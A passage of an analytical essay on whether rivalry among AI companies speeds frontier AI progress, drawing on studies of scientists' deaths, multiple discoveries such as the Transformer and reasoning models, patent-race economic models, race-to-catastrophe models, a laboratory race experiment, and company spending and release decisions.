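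This assumes that the teams' chances are independent. If all ten dismiss the right approach for the same reason, they are little more likely to find it than one team would be. Communication between teams also matters. Clancy describes how scientists on opposite sides of the First World War, cut off from each other's journals, increasingly worked on different topics. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and found nobody in America who could help, although Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

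### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths of researchers give evidence of what a field loses when it loses a particular person, which counting discoveries does not show. The deaths are useful evidence because their timing has nothing to do with how well the research was going.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They identified 5,267 pairs, each consisting of one of these scientists and a medical-school colleague who had published with them. They matched each bereaved colleague with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator was still alive, and compared how the two groups' output changed. For example, if the bereaved group fell from 10 papers a year to 9.6 while the other group rose from 10 to 10.2, the estimated effect of the death would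 be a loss of 0.6 papers a year, or about 6 percent.

Colleagues' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. It fell most for those who worked on the topics closest to the star's. Colleagues whose star had good connections at the main funding agency lost no more than others, so losing the star's ideas seems to have hurt colleagues more than losing the star's influence.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), compared the subfields of 452 star scientists who had died with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a star's death, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published more. In an earlier draft, the outsiders' increase averaged about 8 percent. Their papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant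 to challenge the star.

This supports the view that fields recover from losing individuals, but not the view that someone else makes the discoveries those individuals would have made. The newcomers drew on different earlier research and took their subfields in new directions.

The results apply only loosely to AI companies. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying them to "big science", such as particle physics, where the need for expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. Frontier AI is similar, since an outsider with a new idea needs somebody else's chips to test it at scale. The studies also measured publications and citations, not how long a discovery was delayed. AI researchers who leave a company usually join or start another one, so the field keeps their skills.

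### The Transformer

Other researchers were close to the Transformer in 2017. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. In 2016, a Google team used attention without any recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One member of that team, Jakob Uszkoreit, later helped invent the Transformer.

Facebook's researchers were working on the same problem in a different way. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, they published a translation system that replaced the recurrent network with a convolutional one, a design more common in image recognition. Like the Transformer, it could process all the tokens in a training text at once. The basic Transformer beat a combination of several of these networks with a twenty-third of the compute. Training a single one took about 10^19 operations, roughly three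 times as many as the basic Transformer.

Several well-funded teams wanted a faster replacement for the LSTM, and translation gave them a commercial reason to find one. If the Transformer had been missed, a delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade. It is less clear what they would have found instead. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but nobody in 2017 was choosing designs for how they would perform with a million times more compute. A convolutional network might have become the standard and improved more slowly as developers scaled it up.

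The Transformer has since gained serious competitors. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, keeps a fixed-size memory like an LSTM's but can train in parallel. They reported that, at sizes up to about 3 billion parameters, it matched Transformers twice as large. But Gu and Dao published six and a half years after the Transformer and could compare their design with it. Without the Transformer, more people would have been looking for such a design, though with less idea of what was possible.

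### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek announced its finished model, DeepSeek-R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced its own, Kimi k1.5. Both companies explained how they had trained their models.

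The two companies had found similar methods. Both mainly rewarded the model for reaching the right answer, and both reported that they did not need more elaborate techniques, such as searching through a tree of partial solutions or training a second model to grade each step. This looks like a multiple discovery, which suggests that no particular person at OpenAI was essential to the method.

But both companies had information that OpenAI had lacked. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. Its competitors then knew that the approach worked and was worth spending money on. That knowledge can keep a team going after several failed attempts, when it might otherwise reasonably give up. The four months to R1 therefore measure how fast a rival can reproduce a result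 it has seen. Finding the result independently could have taken much longer.

There is some evidence that DeepSeek was already working toward a reasoning model before OpenAI released o1-preview. In February 2024, seven months before that release, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it would later use for R1, which it had already used to improve a model's mathematics. Other researchers had been training models on the models' own successful reasoning since 2022. Without OpenAI, somebody would probably have built a good reasoning model within a year or two, although that is a guess.

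### The bet on scale

Fewer people believed that a language model would become broadly capable if it were made big enough. OpenAI acted on this idea with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) in February 2019 and GPT-3 (175 billion) in May 2020. GPT-3 was about ten times as large as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. Google and Microsoft could easily have paid for such a model, so money does not explain why OpenAI was first.

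More than one group found evidence for scaling. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported that error falls predictably, following a power law, as the training data grows. They found this in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, more than two years before Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws. But Baidu did not bet heavily on the pattern at the time, whereas OpenAI did and built GPT-3.

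Model sizes give a rough idea of how far ahead OpenAI was. In the year after GPT-2, other companies trained larger language models, ending in February 2020 with Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model, which was 11 times the size of GPT-2. At that pace, another company would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did. In fact, Huawei announced a 200-billion-parameter model in April 2021, and Google's DeepMind published a 280-billion-parameter one in December 2021.

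Nine months is probably an underestimate, because the other companies were partly responding to GPT-2. Without OpenAI, they might have kept building specialised systems for translation and search for several more years. Scaling is also the kind of idea that Clancy considers fragile, since its importance was much clearer afterwards than before. Of the three cases, this is the one where a few people's judgement most plausibly changed the timing. Because their idea was to buy more compute, it is also some evidence against the claim that compute matters and ideas do not.

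### The open-weight lag

Comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a more general estimate of how fast methods spread. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the usual rate of 14 points a year, so the lag in months depends on how one measures it.

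Open-weight developers often have much less compute, which extends the lag beyond the time ideas take to spread. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0. If these estimates are roughly right, better methods and data made up for nearly all of the difference in compute within half a year.

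However, Moonshot may not have found those methods itself. Distillation shortens the lag because a developer can train its model on a rival's answers without learning how the rival produced them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the leading company disappeared, a company that relies on distillation would produce worse models, or at least produce them later.

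The lag therefore depends on how fast ideas spread, on a shortage of compute, which lengthens it, and on distillation, which shortens it. This makes it weak evidence of how long open-weight developers would need to invent the same methods without a leader to follow. But it does show that the closed companies' secrets keep them less than a year ahead, at least on benchmarks.

### Why companies pay so much for researchers

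Companies pay a lot for individual researchers, which may seem strange if competitors catch up that quickly. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for a new AI group after its Llama 4 models had disappointed. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The competition for staff continued in January 2026, when OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab.

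Meta's results improved after its hiring spree. In Epoch AI's data, the new group's first model, Muse Spark, scored 155.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, had scored 157.7, a gap of about two months of progress at the usual rate. But Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so the improvement cannot be credited to the new staff alone.

Anthropic is a stronger example. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. They included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Five years later, Anthropic's best models were within a few ECI points of OpenAI's. The founders had learned how to train large models at OpenAI, and their reputations helped them raise the money to do it.

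This shows that skilled people can create a new frontier company, but OpenAI stayed at the frontier without them. xAI, founded in 2023, had a different group of people and a very large number of chips, and it caught up in about two years. Its Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o3, which was released that April and scored 147.3. A company seems to need a strong team and a lot of compute to reach the frontier, but not any particular person.

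High pay does not imply that one researcher has a large effect on progress. Meta's offer to Deitke of $250 million over four years comes to about $63 million a year, while its capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion. If he made that spending 0.1 percent more productive, the gain would exceed his pay. Companies can therefore pay researchers so much partly because they spend so much on compute.

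People who think racing drives AI progress also argue that a few months' lead is worth these sums only because companies are competing. A company that falls behind can lose customers it may never win back. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta could then be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Meta while hardly changing when the world gets better models. In that case, a researcher's pay can greatly overstate their effect on the pace of progress.

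Speed would be valuable even without competitors. Suppose a better model would add $200 million a month to a company's profits. A monopolist would gain $600 million by having the model three months sooner, so it would want to hire someone who could make that happen. But with no other company bidding for that person, it could probably hire them for a small fraction of the $600 million.

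## Does economic theory say that competition speeds up research?

Even a monopolist has reasons to hurry. Economists have studied how much rivals speed up research mainly with models of a patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to succeed wins the prize. In the simplest models, competition makes the invention arrive sooner, though not always because each firm tries harder.

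### More attempts and more effort

If a firm has a steady 20 percent yearly rate of success at some invention, it will take 1/0.2, or five years, on average to succeed. If three such firms work independently, their rates add up to 60 percent, and the average wait for the first success falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.7 years. The invention arrives sooner, even though no firm works harder, because only the quickest of the three attempts matters. Each additional firm shortens the wait by less than the last.

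Rivals may also change how hard each firm works. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for its research at the start, and a larger payment x buys a higher rate of success h(x). With n identical firms, the average wait for the first success is

E[T] = 1 / (n × h(x))

Once at least two firms are competing, adding another makes each of them spend less, because a rival is now more likely to win and leave it with nothing for its money. But the first success still comes sooner. For example, if a fourth firm joined the three and the rate for each fell from 20 to 17 percent, the combined rate would rise from 60 to 68 percent, and the average wait would fall from 20 months to about 18.

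*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption and got the opposite result for effort. Its firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when any firm succeeds. A firm in a crowded race expects to pay for a shorter time, so working harder costs it less, and working slowly is more likely to lose it the prize. An extra rival therefore makes every firm spend more. If the four firms each raised their rate to 23 percent, the average wait would be 13 months.

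AI developers have both kinds of cost. They commit money to data centres long before they can use them, but they pay for salaries and electricity as they go. Loury's reason for spending less seems weaker for data centres than for most research, because a company that loses one race can still use the same chips to serve customers or train its next model.

In both models, every new firm brings its own resources, but AI companies cannot always do this when chips are scarce. If three firms had to share the first firm's chips equally, and each firm's chance of success at any given time were proportional to its compute, the average wait would still be five years. If that chance grew only with the square root of compute, the wait would fall to 2.9 years. If the invention required a training run too big for any one firm's share, splitting the chips could prevent it altogether.

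A single company can also make several attempts. Sah and Stiglitz showed in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that in some markets the number of firms does not affect the total number of research projects. Their result depends on price competition eliminating profits whenever two firms succeed. Another project then pays off only if all the others fail, whoever owns them, so a large company and a newcomer have the same incentive to start it.

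### How competition changes the prize

Patent-race models usually take the value of winning as given, but competition can also change that value. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. If competitors quickly take away the profits, firms have less reason to spend money on research.

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an established monopolist may have little reason to innovate, because its new product replaces its old one. A monopolist that earns $10 billion a year from its current model and could earn $12 billion from a better one gains only $2 billion a year by developing it. A newcomer that captured the whole market would gain $12 billion.

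A monopolist has more reason to innovate, however, if a newcomer might do so first. According to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that established firms may innovate to keep others out. Suppose the monopolist's profits would fall to $4 billion a year if a newcomer developed the better model first. Developing it is then worth 12 − 4, or $8 billion a year, to the monopolist. This is four times the incentive it had without the threat, although it still has no actual competitor.

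These incentives depend on how long the winner can keep its advantage. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a review of the theory and evidence, Gilbert (2006) found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor gets exclusive rights, and generally weakens it when others can use the invention too. This pattern has important exceptions, and the data only partly supported the theory.

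AI companies are somewhere in between, since their secrets usually keep them ahead only for months. A company could save money by copying others' expensive discoveries, but a few months' lead may be worth more than the saving.

### Laggards who give up

In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, a firm's past research does not affect its chance of success today, so no firm can get ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is hardly a race. In their model, experience accumulates, and the research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end.

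A firm with a tiny head start can then drive out its rival. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even if its rival never quits. The follower can foresee that it will eventually have to give up, so it quits immediately to save money, and the leader does the rest of the research alone.

The follower has a reason to stay if it might overtake the leader. That can happen if the research has several stages and the follower finishes the first one before the leader, or if it can catch up before the leader notices. In both cases, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, but the others drop out once one gets far enough ahead. Papers by Christopher Harris and John Vickers from 1985 and 1987 also studied how falling behind discourages firms.

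The leading AI developers are close together and can catch up with one another quickly, so this theory predicts strong competitive pressure among them. It gives much less reason to think that a company several years behind affects their pace.

### The inverted U

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined several of these ideas in a well-known 2005 paper, *Competition and Innovation*. They studied British companies from 1973 to 1994, treating lower profit margins as a sign of more competition. They measured innovation by counting the companies' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U.

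They explain this by distinguishing industries where firms are level from those with a clear leader. When competition is intense, level firms earn little, so they have a lot to gain by pulling ahead. A firm that is behind has less to gain, because if it catches up, it and the leader will compete closely and both earn low profits.

More competition increases innovation where competition is weak, because evenly matched firms there are comfortable and rarely try to pull ahead, so most industries stay evenly matched. Where competition is already intense, firms quickly pull ahead of each other, so most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition reduces innovation.

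Later research has made the curve look less reliable. In 2012, Juan Correa re-examined the British data and found that competition and innovation rose together until the early 1980s but had no clear relationship afterwards. Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship in American data in 2013. Profit margins are also an awkward measure of competition, since a successful innovation raises them. Aghion and his co-authors tried to deal with this by using policy changes, such as privatisations, that affected competition from outside the industry.

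Even if the curve were reliable, it would be hard to place the AI industry on it. A developer that loses money because it spends heavily on research has a negative profit margin, which would count as extreme competition even if it had few rivals. Patents also don't cover training methods that companies keep secret. The reasoning behind the curve is more useful here than its shape, since it again suggests that competition most affects firms with similarly advanced technology.

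### Gan's model of an AI race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adapts the patent race model to AI. It covers a future "takeoff" period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a research share, the percentage of their compute used to make models more capable. They use another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

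Developers that finish sooner are more likely to win a commercial prize. But faster development also raises the risk of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe caused by one developer would destroy the value of all of them.

With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff period is given by

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where T is the length in months and x is the research share in percent. Gan assumes that a 50 percent share leads to an 18-month takeoff. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. At a fixed research share, this makes research capacity double every 12 months, which is where the 12 comes from.

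If developers halve the research share to 25 percent, √(50/x) becomes 1.41. The term in brackets is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 3.59, or 2 to the power 1.84. T is therefore 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, partly because the square root means that research slows by 29 percent rather than 50. Compute also keeps growing, so after six months each developer has as much compute for research as it would have started with at a 50 percent share.

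Gan's main result is that takeoff lasts 18 months when three developers race, but 69 months under a common rule that sets the research share at the level best for all of them together. If T is 69, the left-hand side of the equation is 53.8, so √(50/x) must be about 28.9 and x about 0.06 percent, which matches the figure in Gan's table. The common rule therefore nearly stops capability research, cutting its share of compute to about one eight-hundredth of what it is under racing.

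| Arrangement in Gan's model | Research share | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

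The common rule is so strict because Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if takeoff lasts 18 months. Delay gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Gan calculates how much one more month must reduce the total hazard before developers accept the delay. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. For racing developers it is

threshold = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

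where N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much finishing a month earlier improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent.

The first term is three times the discount rate because each developer takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The second term comes from the chance to take the prize from the others. With one developer, the second term disappears and the threshold falls to 0.25 percent. A monopolist would therefore go as slowly as developers under the common rule.

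Losing one of several rivals has a much smaller effect. If one of the three developers cut its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. They would then finish in about 20 months instead of 18, according to the equation.

### What Gan assumes

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that racing developers settle on a research share of 50 percent. With κ half as large, they would choose 8 percent and take 29.4 months. The model can show how competition might produce a given speed, but it provides no evidence that competition is doing so now.

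The chance of catastrophe comes from the same scenario. When Gan lowers it to 25 percent, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72 percent, and the equation then gives about 48 months. If there were no danger, even perfectly coordinated developers would finish as fast as they could, because danger is their only reason to wait in the model. Competition speeds up research in this model only by outweighing the developers' reasons for caution.

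Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not developers race, so his model cannot show that racing causes this growth. Using his other assumptions and a research share of 50 percent, we estimate that takeoff would last about 22.5 months if compute doubled once a year and about 32 months if it did not grow at all. If competition is why compute grows so fast, it could speed up progress more than the research share alone suggests.

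The developers' objective in Gan's model does not include revenue from customers, so the model cannot be used to compare competitive pressure with commercial demand as reasons to buy chips.

The prize speeds up research only if developers can keep their discoveries to themselves. If they all published everything immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real open releases are delayed and leave some research private. In his model, an agreement that doesn't limit research, such as the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, would not slow the race.

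### When rivals can see each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it, whereas real companies can respond to what others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

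A firm continues development roughly as long as the percentage gain in profits is greater than the risk of disaster. If another month would raise its profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk, it continues. If the risk is 4 percent, it prefers to stop, provided the other firm stops too.

When each firm can immediately see what the other does, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain, because each knows its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue. Even so, competing firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further.

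If two firms learn about each other's decisions only after a long delay, they may never stop, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. But faster detection can also do harm. A firm that is unsure whether its rival will ever stop may prefer to wait and see, and it loses less by waiting if it will find out quickly.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can also choose their speed and pause without giving up. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the hazard is low and hold back to let safety catch up if it is high. At hazard levels in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Two rivals can therefore restrain each other without an outside rule.

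Such restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Hidden progress is a realistic assumption for AI, since Anthropic's recent speed-up showed mainly in models it had not released. In the 1983 patent-race model, too, delays in learning about a rival's progress kept the race going by giving the follower time to catch up.

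These two 2026 models show that the effect of a rival depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much firms know about each other. Neither model includes the cost of development, so they are little help in estimating how much firms would spend on compute.

### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play as companies in a race, and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs and chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately.

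The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

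Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants responded to their opponents. For participants in an average position in the race who had played safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the idea that one competitor's haste encourages the other's, although the study cannot establish cause and effect.

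The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After participants had chosen unsafe development themselves, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again.

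Participants who fell behind also could not drop out to save money, so the experiment does not test the theory that laggards give up. It also cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because nobody played alone. Unsafe development paid more in every round, so some people would probably have chosen it even without an opponent.

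## Do AI companies move faster because of their rivals?

AI companies watch each other closely, but this doesn't show that competition speeds them up, because they might have moved just as fast without rivals. Better evidence comes from cases where a company changed its plans because of something a rival did, for example by bringing a release forward, moving staff to another project or ordering more chips. Journalists have documented several such cases since 2022.

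### Emergencies at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a similar system, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in a very limited form. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a wider release and left after executives turned them down, according to the Wall Street Journal. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It opened Bard to the first users in March and merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

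Google already had the technology and the money, so a rival's product very probably caused the change. But ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, and Google might have hurried just as much if it had learned this from its own trial. Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, so the immediate effect was that Google released an existing model to the public sooner. Any effect on research came later, through the merger.

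OpenAI may have rushed ChatGPT's release for a similar reason. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release it quickly after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic did have one, but TIME reported that it had chosen not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. If both reports are right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, because OpenAI sped up after only hearing about the chatbot.

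In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is about as direct an admission as outsiders are likely to get that a rival affected a company's release schedule. But OpenAI had already announced o3-mini, the model it released four days after his post, and had planned to release it around that time.

OpenAI's best-known code red came that December, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. According to the Wall Street Journal and The Information, Altman sent staff a memo telling them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, which is far too soon to have trained a frontier model in response. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the company had been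 working on it for many months. Gemini 3 therefore changed what OpenAI's staff worked on and may have brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward by a few weeks, but it cannot have been the reason OpenAI built the model.

These cases are good evidence that rivals affect when companies release models, but much weaker evidence that rivals affect how fast companies learn to build better ones. That speed depends on research and on chips ordered years earlier.

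### GPT-4's year in the lead

One way to look for an effect on capability is to compare a period when one company was far ahead with one when several were close. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

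While GPT-4 led, the top score rose only from 125.8 to 126.9 in one edition of Epoch AI's data. Once the lead began to pass between companies, the top score rose about 15 points a year. At first glance, it seems that the leader slowed down when it had no close rival, and that progress resumed when others caught up.

Frequent changes of leader are weaker evidence than they seem that rivalry speeds companies up. Companies of similar strength will keep overtaking each other whether or not they react to each other. If three companies ignored each other but improved at the same steady rate, and each released a model every six months, with the releases staggered two months apart, the lead would change every two months. The count of lead changes also includes models that replaced others from the same company, as GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5, which would happen even under a monopoly.

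GPT-4 was also unusually good for when it was released. If one model arrives a year ahead of the trend, the record shows a jump followed by a flat year, even if every company is working at a constant pace. The flat year is then the time rivals needed to catch up.

AI companies also faced competitive pressure that year. Google had declared a "code red" three months before GPT-4 came out, and it spent 2023 building Gemini to compete with OpenAI. OpenAI itself was probably under less pressure than it was later, but a leading company's release dates are a poor guide to what it is doing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so an outsider looking only at released models would have thought the company was making no progress during those months.

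Data centres add a longer delay because they usually take a year or more to build, and the chips to fill them were scarce in 2023. If ChatGPT set off a spending race, most of the race's effect on capability should have appeared in 2024 and 2025, when progress sped up. But the extra computing power would have arrived in the same years if ChatGPT had only shown companies that customers would pay.

The last confounder is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Their scores have risen more than twice as fast as those of other models, so much of the contrast between GPT-4's year and the years after it could come from a change in training methods. OpenAI introduced that change when it was already competing closely with Anthropic and Google. It may have looked for a new method because of them, or found one because its researchers had been working on reasoning for years. The comparison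 fits the racing explanation, but it would look much the same if racing had made no difference.

### Who are the chips for?

The effect of rivals might show more clearly in companies' spending, since most of the money goes to chips. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach as much as 2.5 percent of US GDP in 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

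Executives have often said that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. He added that Google could find other uses for the data centres. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was riskier because Meta could be unprepared if superintelligence arrived early.

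Pichai did not say in his remark what Google would lose by underinvesting, and a company with too few chips loses sales even if it has no competitors. Zuckerberg's remark fits the racing explanation better, since being "out of position" matters mainly if somebody else is in position. Both men were also defending heavy spending to shareholders, who might not accept fear of a rival as a sufficient reason.

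The alternative explanation is that customer demand justifies the spending. In 2025, sales alone gave little evidence of this. If chips and data centres last five years on average, $410 billion worth costs about $82 billion a year, before electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic ended that year with combined annualised revenue of roughly $30 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's had reached nearly $70 billion by the autumn of 2026, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Their combined revenue was therefore about $135 billion, compared with a yearly cost of $145 billion for the investments planned for 2026.

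These sums are crude because the four companies also use their data centres for ordinary cloud services, advertising and their own AI products, and the two developers spend only part of their revenue on computing. But revenue grew more than fourfold while investment less than doubled, so customer demand explains the spending of 2026 fairly well. It explains the spending of 2023 to 2025 only if the companies expected this growth, and they ordered much of the hardware behind the recent progress in those years.

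*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing power. A company that turns away paying customers has a reason to buy chips even if it does not fear losing those customers to a rival.

Looking at which companies spend, and on whom, is a better way to tell whether rivalry or customer demand drives the spending. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own AI chips. A company that sells computing power would make that deal, but not if it cared above all about staying ahead of Anthropic. Apple has plenty of cash and the same competitors as Google and Microsoft, but no cloud business through which to sell computing power. Its capital spending in 2025 was only about $13 billion, and it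 later arranged to use Google's models in Siri. Among the big spenders, Meta is the hardest to explain by customer demand because it sold almost no computing power to outsiders in 2025, although AI also helps it sell advertising.

Expected revenue can also limit a company's spending, even when it fears its rivals. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), the host asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expected transformative AI within a few years. Amodei answered that a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough for the revenue it hoped to have and that revenue came a year late.

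### What would a monopolist do?

If one company owned all the frontier models and faced the same customers, it would charge more, sell less and need fewer chips to serve them. In a textbook model with a straight-line demand curve and n identical companies that each decide how much to sell, total sales are n/(n + 1) of what they would be under perfect competition. A monopolist would sell half of that amount and three companies would together sell three-quarters, so the monopolist would need two-thirds as many chips as the three companies.

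That large difference in the number of chips amounts to a modest delay. If the monopolist's computing power still grew fivefold a year, it would reach any given level about three months later (log 1.5 / log 5 years). The delay would keep increasing only if the lack of rivals also reduced the growth rate.

The monopolist could also put its training compute to better use, because rivals do many training runs that mostly repeat each other. Suppose three rivals each spend $10 billion on training similar models. A monopolist could spend $20 billion, a third less than their total, and train a model with twice the compute of any of theirs.

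It is less clear that a monopolist would want to spend the $20 billion soon. Part of what a company earns from a better model comes from winning its rivals' customers, and a monopolist has no rivals. Google before ChatGPT is the closest real example. It led the field in language models, earned most of its money from search advertising, and was in no hurry to offer a chatbot that might replace search. But nobody knew then how popular chatbots would be, and Google also worried that false or offensive answers would hurt its reputation. A monopolist that had seen the demand of 2026 would have much more reason to hurry than Google had in 2021.

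### Anthropic's promise to pause

If rivals make companies go faster, companies should find it hard to slow down alone. Several tried to do so in 2026.

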